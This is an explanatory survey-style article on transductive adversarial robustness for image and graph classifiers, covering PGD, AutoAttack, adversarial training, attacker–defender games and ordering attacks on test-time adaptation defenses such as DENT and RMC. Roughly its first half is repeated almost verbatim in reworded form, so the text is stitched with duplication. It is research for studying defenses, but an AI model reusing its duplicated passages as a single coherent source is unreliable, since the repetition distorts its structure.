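# Transductive adversarial robustness and whether attackers can anticipate adaptation

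## Adversarial examples and learning from test inputs

Transductive adversarial robustness is an area of machine learning that studies classifiers that keep learning after an attacker has acted. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Engineers ordinarily train a classifier and freeze it before putting it to use, so anyone who gets a copy can search for inputs on which it fails. In a transductive defense, the defender first collects the inputs that need labels, which an attacker may already have altered, learns from them without knowing their true labels, and only then classifies them. Since about 2020, researchers have studied whether acting after the attacker gives the defender an advantage or mostly makes the defense harder to test.

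### How attackers find adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual two conditions, which are that the altered input x′ is close to the original x and that the model assigns x′ a label other than the true one, y. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and the conventional budget for small color images is 8/255. Each color value in such an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one by at most 8, a change people rarely notice.

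Adversarial inputs rarely occur by accident, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so someone has to look for them. A toy calculation shows why. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 numbers that we can rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a two-class model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that a cat picture scores +1.5. Random noise that shifts every value up or down by 8/255 mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each shift so that all 3,072 lower the score. The score then drops by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93, to −0.43, and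 the model answers "dog".

Real networks are not simple sums, so the attacker proceeds in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient, which tells for each color value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. One step is

x_new = Proj( x_old + α · sign(gradient of L at x_old) ),

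where α is the step size and Proj pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. With a step of 2/255, the toy score runs 1.5, 1.02, 0.54, 0.05, −0.43. A fifth step would carry the values 10/255 away from where they started, and the projection returns them to 8/255.

PGD uses the model's gradients, so it requires a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. Defenders generally assume the attacker has this knowledge, because they consider a defense that depends on keeping the model secret fragile. An attacker without access to the model can still try a transfer attack, running PGD on a similar model and hoping the result works on the real one.

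### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after the attack. Brau and colleagues define the ideal quantity as the probability that the model labels an input correctly and gives the same label to every input within the attack budget around it. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers report accuracy against the attacks they tried. The reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might have succeeded where these failed.

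Defenses can be much less robust than their evaluations suggest. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, though nearly all had been evaluated with attacks meant to target them specifically. One defense made the network's output jump about so that its gradients were useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and reduced robust accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

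*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, to make weak evaluations less common. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

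AutoAttack works well on the models it was built for. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. For plain networks, the two differ by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The gap is larger when a defense adds an unusual component. MeanSparse, which inserts an extra filtering operation into an already robust network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the filter. Another entry, built around a differential equation, falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. A defense that retrains itself at test time differs from a plain network much more than either of these does, so a good AutoAttack score by itself is weak evidence that such a defense is robust.

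### Adversarial training and the static yardstick

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, which attacks each training example and then trains the model on the attacked version. An inner optimization looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss, and an outer optimization adjusts the model's weights to minimize that worst-case loss. In practice, trainers approximate the inner optimization with about ten PGD steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) estimates that this makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as a normal one. The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because ten steps may miss the worst perturbation.

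The result is a static model, one that stays fixed from before the attacker moves. Learning theorists call this setting inductive. Any claim that learning from test inputs helps has to be a claim about improvement over static models, so it matters how good they are. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the record looks like this:

| Static model | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
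|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as Madry and colleagues published it in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best leaderboard entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 73.71% model led the leaderboard in April 2026 and was still first in the ranking that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reproduced in June. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the higher figure, for a different type of network trained for longer. That network was not on the leaderboard in April, but it is a plain adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack has been reliable on networks of that kind. The figure to compare against is therefore 74 to 75%, a little above the 71.1% that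 papers from 2024 cite.

Most of the progress since 2018 has come from scale and synthetic training images, of which the Bartoldson model used hundreds of millions. Early transductive defenses started from much smaller networks, so a fair test is whether they beat their own starting models under equally strong attacks. Only a new defense with a training budget comparable to the Bartoldson model's needs to beat 75%.

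Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best undefended model, which is 99.5% accurate. The robust models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate. The average gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

Accuracy of 100% under attack is probably not the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. They judged that 727 no longer recognizably showed the labeled object, and estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. This estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but the team's extrapolation from training runs of many sizes also levels off near 90%.

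The RobustBench leaderboard does not include transductive defenses. It admits only models that use no randomness and run no optimization loop when they answer, and a defense that retrains on its inputs runs such a loop. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) attributes the exclusion to the fact that attackers have often broken such mechanisms and that evaluating them takes more care and more computing. The rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it leaves the field without a standard one for defenses that adapt.

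### Learning from the test inputs

Transductive learning is older than adversarial examples. A transductive learner receives labeled training examples together with the unlabeled test inputs, and is judged only on how well it labels those inputs. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik, whose 1998 textbook is the usual reference, argued that someone who needs answers for particular cases should not first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for all cases.

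Semi-supervised learning also combines labeled and unlabeled examples, but its goal is different. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) explains that it is judged by its performance on future inputs from the same source. If a hospital has 500 unread scans, a transductive learner uses them to get those same 500 right, while a semi-supervised learner uses them, probably along with many thousands more, to build a better model for next year's patients. The distinction matters under attack because the transductive defender is judged on the altered scans themselves, and so can fit a response to that batch even if it would be useless on any other.

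The adaptation rule, written Γ, is the procedure that turns the received inputs into a model or into decisions about those inputs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, observe that much of the literature uses other names for the same thing, such as "test-time adaptation" and "dynamic defenses". They exclude defenses that pass each input through a fixed clean-up filter and then to a frozen model, because nothing in them learns.

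All this requires that the defender can wait. Many systems already label inputs in batches, often overnight. When an answer has to be immediate, checking the input again later may still be worthwhile. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could rerun an offensive-image detector daily to block images it had missed, and that a hospital could recognize a new disease some weeks late from a cluster of odd lung scans. They also mention messaging services, where privacy rules may forbid anyone to label the private messages that the classifier must handle.

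### Thresholds, intervals and VC dimension

Theorems about learning depend on how rich the learner's class of classifiers is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is named after Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis.

A threshold classifier on a line labels every number at or above some cutoff "yes" and every number below it "no". Moving the cutoff can give a single point either label, but no cutoff labels the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no", so thresholds have VC dimension 1. An interval classifier labels numbers between two endpoints "yes" and all others "no". Intervals can produce all four labelings of two points, but they cannot label three points "yes", "no", "yes" from left to right, so they have VC dimension 2.

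A class of classifiers with a small VC dimension is easy to learn. If training and test inputs come from the same source and some classifier in the class is perfect, a classifier learned from n examples has an error rate of roughly d/n, where d is the class's VC dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so with 2,000 examples the error rate is about one in a thousand. Large neural networks have VC dimensions so high that these bounds are not useful for them, so the theorems and the experiments on image networks are largely separate bodies of evidence.

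In the realizable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors. Under attack, this assumption has a weak form, which counts only errors on the original points, and a strong form, which also counts errors on any point the attacker can move them to. For example, suppose the point 0.50 is a "no" and the point 0.52 is a "yes". A threshold at 0.51 labels both correctly. But if the attacker can move each point by up to 0.03, the "no" can reach 0.53 and the "yes" can reach 0.49, so no threshold labels both correctly after every possible move. The problem is realizable for ordinary errors but not for robust ones, so a theorem that assumes realizability has to specify which errors it counts.

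A defender may also use a selective classifier, which can abstain, or decline to answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. The "yes" training points run from 3 to 5, and the nearest "no" points are at 1 and 8. The interval must then start between 1 and 3 and end between 5 and 8. A classifier that abstains in those two gaps makes no mistakes, whatever inputs an attacker sends. Abstaining everywhere would avoid mistakes too, so any sensible scoring also counts false rejections, where the defender abstains on an unaltered input.

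A variation on this example, also from Goldwasser and colleagues, is the simplest case I know of in which the learner succeeds by using the test inputs.

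## Adversarial examples and learning from test inputs

Transductive adversarial robustness is an area of machine learning that studies classifiers that keep learning after an attacker has acted. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Engineers usually train a classifier and freeze it before use, so anyone who gets a copy can take their time searching for inputs on which it fails. In a transductive defense, the defender first collects the inputs that need labels, which an attacker may already have altered, and learns from them without knowing their true labels before classifying them. Since about 2020, researchers have studied whether adapting after the attacker gives the defender an advantage or mostly makes the defense harder to test.

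### How attackers find adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual two conditions: the altered input x′ is close to the original x, and the model assigns x′ a label other than the true one, y. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The conventional budget for small color images is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each color value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 8. People rarely notice changes this small.

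Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial examples rarely turn up by accident; someone has to look for them. A toy calculation shows why. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a two-class model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that a cat picture scores +1.5. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by 8/255 mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can instead choose the direction of each shift so that all 3,072 lower the score. It then drops by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93, to −0.43, and the model answers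 "dog".

Real networks are not simple sums, so the attacker proceeds in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient, which gives for each color value the direction that increases the loss. One step is

x_new = Proj( x_old + α · sign(gradient of L at x_old) ),

where α is the step size and Proj pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. With a step of 2/255, the toy score runs 1.5, 1.02, 0.54, 0.05, −0.43. A fifth step would carry the values 10/255 away from where they started, and the projection returns them to 8/255.

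PGD needs the model's gradients, so it requires a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. Defenders generally assume the attacker has this knowledge, because they consider a defense fragile if it depends on keeping the model secret. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access runs PGD on a similar model and hopes the resulting inputs also fool the real one.

### Measuring robustness

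Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after the attack. Brau and colleagues define the ideal quantity as the probability that the model labels an input correctly and gives the same label to every input within the attack budget around it. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network, so researchers report accuracy against the attacks they tried. The reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might have succeeded where these failed.

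The gap can be very large. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though nearly all had come with evaluations meant to target the specific defense. One defense made the network's output so erratic that its gradients were useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and reduced robust accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

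*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, to make weak evaluations less common. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

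AutoAttack works well on ordinary fixed networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and for plain adversarially trained networks the two differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The gap is larger when a defense adds an unusual component. MeanSparse, which inserts an extra filtering operation into an already robust network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the filter. Another entry, built around a differential equation, falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. A defense that retrains itself at test time differs from a fixed network much more than either of these, so a good AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence that such a defense is robust.

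### Adversarial training and the static yardstick

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, which attacks each training example and trains the model on the attacked version. The inner optimization problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to minimize that worst-case loss. In practice, trainers approximate the inner problem with about ten PGD steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) estimates that each training iteration then takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. Because ten steps may miss the worst perturbation, the method does not guarantee robustness.

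The result is a static model, which is fixed before the attack and does not change during it. Learning theorists call this setting inductive. Static models are the baseline that learning from test inputs has to improve on, so it matters how good they are. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a model trained by Bartoldson and colleagues led the leaderboard in April 2026 and was still first in the ranking that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reproduced in June. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher robust accuracy from a different type of network trained for longer.

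| Static model | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as Madry and colleagues published it in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best leaderboard entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last model was missing from the leaderboard in April, but it is a plain adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack has proved dependable on such networks. A reasonable figure for comparison is therefore 74 to 75%, a little above the 71.1% that papers from 2024 cite.

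Much of the recent progress has come from scale and synthetic training images; the Bartoldson model used hundreds of millions of them. A transductive defense that starts from a much smaller network should be judged by whether it beats its own starting model under an equally strong attack, not by whether it reaches 75%.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best undefended model, which is 99.5% accurate, and found that the robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on average. The average gap was 7.6 points when the comparison was with undefended models of the same or a similar design.

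100% accuracy is probably the wrong target under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. By their criterion, 727 of the altered images no longer showed the labeled object, and they estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. This estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but the team's extrapolation from training runs of many sizes also levels off near 90%.

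The RobustBench leaderboard excludes transductive defenses. It admits only models that use no randomness and run no optimization loop when they answer, and a defense that retrains on its inputs runs such a loop. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) says these mechanisms are excluded because attackers have often broken them and because evaluating them takes more care and computing. The rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it leaves adaptive defenses without a standard ranking.

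### Learning from the test inputs

Transductive learning is older than this line of work. A transductive learner receives labeled training examples together with the unlabeled test inputs, and only has to label those inputs. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik, whose 1998 textbook is the usual reference, argued that someone who needs answers for particular cases should not first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for all cases.

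Semi-supervised learning also combines labeled examples with unlabeled ones, but it has a different goal. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from transductive learning by its test, which is performance on future inputs from the same source. Suppose a hospital has 500 unread scans. A transductive learner uses them to label those same scans correctly. A semi-supervised learner uses them, probably along with many thousands more, to build a better model for next year's patients. The difference matters more under attack, because the transductive defender is scored on the same scans that the attacker altered and can fit a response to that batch that would be useless on any other.

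The adaptation rule, usually written Γ, is the procedure that turns the received inputs into a model or into decisions about those inputs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, note that defenses that use such a rule have other names, including "test-time adaptation" and "dynamic defenses". They exclude defenses that pass each input through a fixed clean-up filter and then a frozen model, because nothing in them learns.

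All this requires that the defender can wait before answering. Many systems already label their inputs in batches. When a system must answer immediately, rechecking its answers later may still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could rerun its offensive-image detector daily and block images it had missed, and that a hospital could find a cluster of odd lung scans and recognize a new disease, though somewhat late. They also mention messaging services, where privacy rules may forbid anyone from labeling the private messages the classifier will have to process.

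### Thresholds, intervals and VC dimension

Theorems about learning depend on how rich a class of classifiers the learner chooses from. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is named after Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis.

A threshold classifier on a line answers "yes" for every number at or above a cutoff and "no" below it. It can give a single point either label, but with two points it cannot answer "yes" on the left one and "no" on the right one, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. An interval classifier answers "yes" between two endpoints and "no" elsewhere. It can produce all four labelings of two points, but it cannot label three points "yes", "no", "yes" in order, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

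Classes of classifiers with a small VC dimension are easy to learn. When training and test inputs come from the same source and some classifier in the class is perfect, learning from n examples gives an error rate of roughly d/n, where d is the VC dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so 2,000 examples give an error rate of about one in a thousand. Large neural networks have VC dimensions so high that these bounds are of little use for them, so the theorems and the experiments on image networks are largely separate bodies of evidence.

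In the realizable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors. Under attack, the weak form of this assumption rules out ordinary errors, which are mistakes on the original points, and the strong form rules out robust errors, which are mistakes anywhere the attacker can move those points. For example, suppose the point 0.50 is a "no" and the point 0.52 is a "yes". A threshold at 0.51 labels both correctly. If the attacker can move each point by up to 0.03, the "no" can reach 0.53 and the "yes" can reach 0.49, so no threshold labels both correctly under every allowed move. This problem satisfies only the weak form, so anyone who states a theorem for the realizable case has to specify which form they assume.

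A defender may also abstain, or decline to answer, and a classifier that can do this is called selective. Suppose the correct label is "yes" inside an unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the "yes" training points run from 3 to 5 and the nearest "no" points are at 1 and 8, the interval's endpoints lie between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 8. A classifier that abstains in those two gaps makes no mistakes, whatever inputs an attacker sends. Abstaining everywhere would also avoid all mistakes, so a sensible score also counts false rejections, where the defender abstains on an unaltered input.

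Goldwasser and colleagues vary this example to show how seeing the test inputs can help the defender. Suppose every training point is a "no". The true interval must then lie in one of the gaps between neighboring training points, but the training data can't show which one. A static classifier can abstain in every gap, which means nearly everywhere, or it can answer "no" throughout, in which case an attacker who knows the true interval can send a thousand copies of a single "yes" point. A defender who sees the inputs first can abstain only in gaps that hold more than, say, five test points and answer "no" elsewhere. The attacker can then cause at most five errors, even knowing the rule. Genuine inputs spread out much as the training points did, so few gaps exceed that limit by chance.

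### Why moving last looked promising

The hope for image networks was less precise. An attacker who runs PGD on a static model is attacking the same function that will later label the image. A transductive defense produces its final model only after the attacker has submitted the inputs, and that model depends on them. PGD on the original model therefore becomes a transfer attack against a different model. Early defenses such as RMC and DENT, which adjust a network to the inputs they receive, drew on this idea, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the general motivation for the approach.

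However, a white-box attacker also knows the adaptation rule and can draft an attack, run Γ on it, inspect the resulting model and revise the attack. This takes computing time, and the attacker cannot reproduce the defender's model exactly if the defender makes random choices after the inputs arrive.

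## Who moves last, and what each side knows

How closely an attacker can simulate the defender's response depends on who sees which inputs, in what order, and what each side keeps secret. Early papers often left these rules unstated. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) introduced DENT and claimed that it has a "last move advantage" because its update always follows the attack. Chen and colleagues then defined a game in which researchers can test such claims.

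### The one-round game

The basic version has a single round:

1. A labeled training set D and a labeled test set V come from the same source.
2. The defender may train a starting model F on D.
3. The attacker receives V with its labels, and also knows D, F and the adaptation rule Γ. The attacker alters each test input within the perturbation budget and sends the altered inputs, U′, without labels.
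4. The defender runs Γ on F, D and U′ and gets an adapted model, Γ(U′) for short.
5. A referee who holds the true labels scores Γ(U′) on U′ and on nothing else.

The defender never sees the original inputs and does not know which ones the attacker changed.

Against a static model, the attacker looks for the U′ that maximizes L(F, U′), where L is the loss measured with the true labels. In the transductive game the attacker maximizes

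L( Γ(U′), U′ ).

U′ now appears twice because the defender learns from the same inputs that the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker can therefore change an input to push it over the model's decision boundary or to move the boundary for other inputs.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a threshold classifier has its cutoff at 0.50. The test points 0.30, 0.38 and 0.44 are "no", the points 0.80 and 0.85 are "yes", and the attacker may move each point by up to 0.10. Against the fixed cutoff, moving 0.44 to 0.54 causes an error. Now suppose the defender adapts by placing the cutoff in the middle of the widest gap between neighboring test points. After the same attack, the widest gap runs from 0.54 to 0.80, so the cutoff moves to 0.67 and every answer is correct. An attacker who knows the rule can also move 0.38 to 0.28 and 0.80 to 0.70. The widest gap then runs from 0.30 to 0.54,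 so the cutoff moves to 0.42 and the defender labels 0.54 "yes". The defender still classifies the two additional points correctly, so moving them helps the attacker only by shifting the cutoff.

With neural networks, Γ is usually a training procedure that minimizes its own loss. The attacker then faces a bilevel optimization problem, because the quality of an attack depends on the model that the defender's training produces. PGD would need a gradient that accounts for how changing an input changes the whole training run, and Chen and colleagues regard Γ as far from differentiable in practice.

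### Four kinds of defense in the same game

The definition also covers defenses that do not learn from the test inputs. The table below shows which parts of a defense are already in place when the attacker moves.

| Defense | In place before the attack | Depends on the received inputs | What the attacker has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | The whole classifier | Nothing | Nothing |
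| Sanitizing inputs before a fixed model | The classifier and the clean-up procedure | The cleaned version of each input | What the clean-up does to each altered input |
| Retraining the model, as in RMC and DENT | The training data, the starting model and Γ | The model's parameters | The model that the altered inputs will produce |
| Goldwasser and colleagues' selective classifier | The classifier and the rule for abstaining | The region where the classifier answers | Where the defender will abstain |

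Attackers broke most sanitizing defenses by replacing the clean-up step with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. This doesn't work as easily against a defense that retrains, because a training run is much harder to approximate than a filter.

The model of Goldwasser and colleagues gives the defender less freedom than retraining does. The defender first trains a classifier h. The attacker, who knows h, can then replace any number of test inputs with any inputs it chooses. The defender then chooses the region S in which h will answer. By this point the attacker may have found every mistake h makes, and the defender can decline to answer but can't correct h. The defender is scored on the share of attacked test inputs that fall in S and are misclassified, and on the share of original test inputs that fall outside S, even though it never sees the originals.

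If an attacker changes every image very slightly and the originals lie inside S, this scoring rule gives the defender a perfect score for abstaining on all the changed images, although no user receives an answer. In the game without abstention, the defender would have to label every image, so results from the two games are not directly comparable. Under this rule, a guarantee against arbitrary changes also covers small changes, but it does not imply robust accuracy.

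### What the attacker knows

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models a white-box attack on a static model as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker follows. It models a transfer attack as a game of simultaneous moves, since neither side can react to the other. A transductive defender commits to Γ before the attacker moves and runs it afterward. How much this later step helps the defender depends on whether it contains anything the attacker could not have computed in advance.

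Researchers use the word "adaptive" for attackers in different ways, which has caused some confusion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, points out that machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows about the defense, while security researchers assume that knowledge by default. Chen and colleagues use the word more strictly, for attacks that make explicit use of Γ. Wang and colleagues optimize an attack against the starting model with DENT's updates switched off, and they call it adaptive. Chen and colleagues call the same kind of attack on RMC non-adaptive, because the attacker never works out what the updates will do. "Anticipating attack" is the clearer term for an attack in which the attacker does work this out.

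Some recent papers still claim robustness only against weaker attackers. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a defense called SAFER and tests it mainly against attacks computed in advance on an independent model. It also includes a stress test in which the attacker knows about SAFER's random image transformations, but it leaves defending against a fully informed attacker as an open challenge. These results are useful where attackers lack access, but they do not show how much adapting last helps against a white-box attacker.

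### Changing one rule at a time

Private randomness, meaning random choices the defender makes after receiving U′, helps the defender because the attacker's rehearsal uses different random numbers. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to several copies of an input and takes a vote. If there are few copies and the attacker knows the noise, the attacker can easily find an input that the vote misclassifies. Drawing the noise after the attack prevents this. The benefit is limited, though, if different draws produce models that fail on the same inputs, because an attack that works on the rehearsed model will then usually work on the real one.

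Some transductive defenses have no private randomness. Wang and colleagues state that DENT's update is deterministic given the input, the model and earlier updates, and DENT discards its updates after each batch. An attacker who knows the whole batch can therefore compute the adapted model exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can likewise know what S will be for any test set under their algorithms, and they prove their guarantees against that attacker.

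Real systems receive many batches, so Chen and colleagues extend the game to several rounds. A stateless defender such as DENT starts afresh each round, so the attacker repeats the one-round game. *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing* (2020) introduced RMC, which keeps state by adapting the model to one input and continuing from that adapted model when the next input arrives. If this state leaks, the attacker starts each round knowing the current model; otherwise, the attacker has to estimate it.

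Hiding the state helps mainly when combined with private randomness or with inputs the attacker cannot see. If Γ is deterministic and the attacker has seen every input so far, the attacker can reconstruct the state by replaying the earlier rounds. Otherwise, a leak of the state can help the attacker significantly. In *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies models that several users adapt jointly, an attacker who saw the current parameters did more damage than one who worked from an approximate copy.

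An attacker can have the defender's leaked state and still not anticipate its next update. In one attack from the original RMC evaluation, the attacker ran PGD in each round on the model left from the previous round, so it had the defender's latest state but ignored the upcoming update. Chen and colleagues kept the state hidden in all their own experiments, which makes the attacker's task harder.

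In a naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass batches to the defender in the order they arrive. In an adversarially ordered game, the attacker can collect many inputs and decide which ones the defender sees together. Chen and colleagues note that all earlier work assumed natural order, which favors the defender. For instance, Wang and colleagues use a fixed test set, so the attacker can alter every input but can't choose the inputs.

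A perturbation budget such as 8/255 does not limit how an attacker orders the images. Against DENT, Chen and colleagues attacked up to 256 images at a time, sorted them by label, and sent them in that order. DENT works on batches of 128, so with ten classes a sorted batch contains images from only about half of them. The version of DENT they tested adjusts the model to make each prediction confident and to spread the predictions in a batch across all the classes. On a sorted batch, this spreading pushes some predictions toward classes that are not there, which is probably why reordering brought DENT's robust accuracy below that of the static models it started from.

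A defender who receives a single input, rather than a batch, has little to learn from. RMC therefore looks up the 1,024 most similar examples in a store of clean and attacked training images and fine-tunes the model on them. A batch also contains information about how the inputs relate to each other, which exposed the repeated point in the interval example.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that batch size can limit what any learner achieves in their game. For some classes of classifiers, the expected sum of errors and rejections is at least a constant times √(d/min(m, n)), where d is the VC dimension, m the number of test inputs and n the number of training examples. With plenty of training data, going from 10,000 test inputs to 100 raises this lower bound tenfold. Batches also have a drawback, because they let one input affect the answer given for another.

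**All or part of the batch.** Chen and colleagues allow the attacker to alter every input in the batch. An attacker who controls only some of them has less influence over Γ(U′). If the attacker also cannot see the other inputs, even a deterministic rule becomes hard to simulate. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies such an attacker, who shares a batch with other users and knows the starting model but not the adaptation rule. In this setting, the attacker's inputs can cause errors on other users' unaltered inputs, which cannot happen when a static model handles each input separately.

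Removing the perturbation budget helps the attacker so much that the defender needs the option to abstain. Under a small budget, an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the original label still applies. Without a budget, the attacker can submit something unlike any training example, and the correct label is whatever the true rule assigns to it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the extreme case of training data concentrated on a single point, which provides no basis for labeling anything else.

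### Graph learning and the clean test set

The word "transductive" does not specify when the defender sees the test inputs, and research on graphs shows why the timing matters. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network predicts each paper's topic from the features of that paper and its neighbors. Usually, a few nodes in one large graph have labels, and the task is to label the rest. The unlabeled nodes are present during training, so this is transductive learning in Vapnik's sense.

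Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that it is unrealistic to assume the model stays fixed while an attacker changes the graph, because the learner trains on the test nodes. Chen and colleagues later reached the same conclusion for images. Zügner and colleagues had the attacker change edges and node features first, then trained the network on the altered graph and measured its errors. This is a bilevel problem with the same order of moves as the one-round game. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) extended the attack from single target nodes to overall accuracy. Their attacker knew less than the one in Chen and colleagues' game. It had neither the classifier nor the test labels, so it trained a substitute model and used that model's predictions as labels.

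Research on adversarial training for graphs kept the transductive training, in which the learner sees all the test nodes, but had the attacker change the graph afterward and tested the model without retraining it. The defender thus saw the clean test set before the attack, which never happens in the one-round game. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) lists eight earlier papers with this setup, one of which also tested attacks before training.

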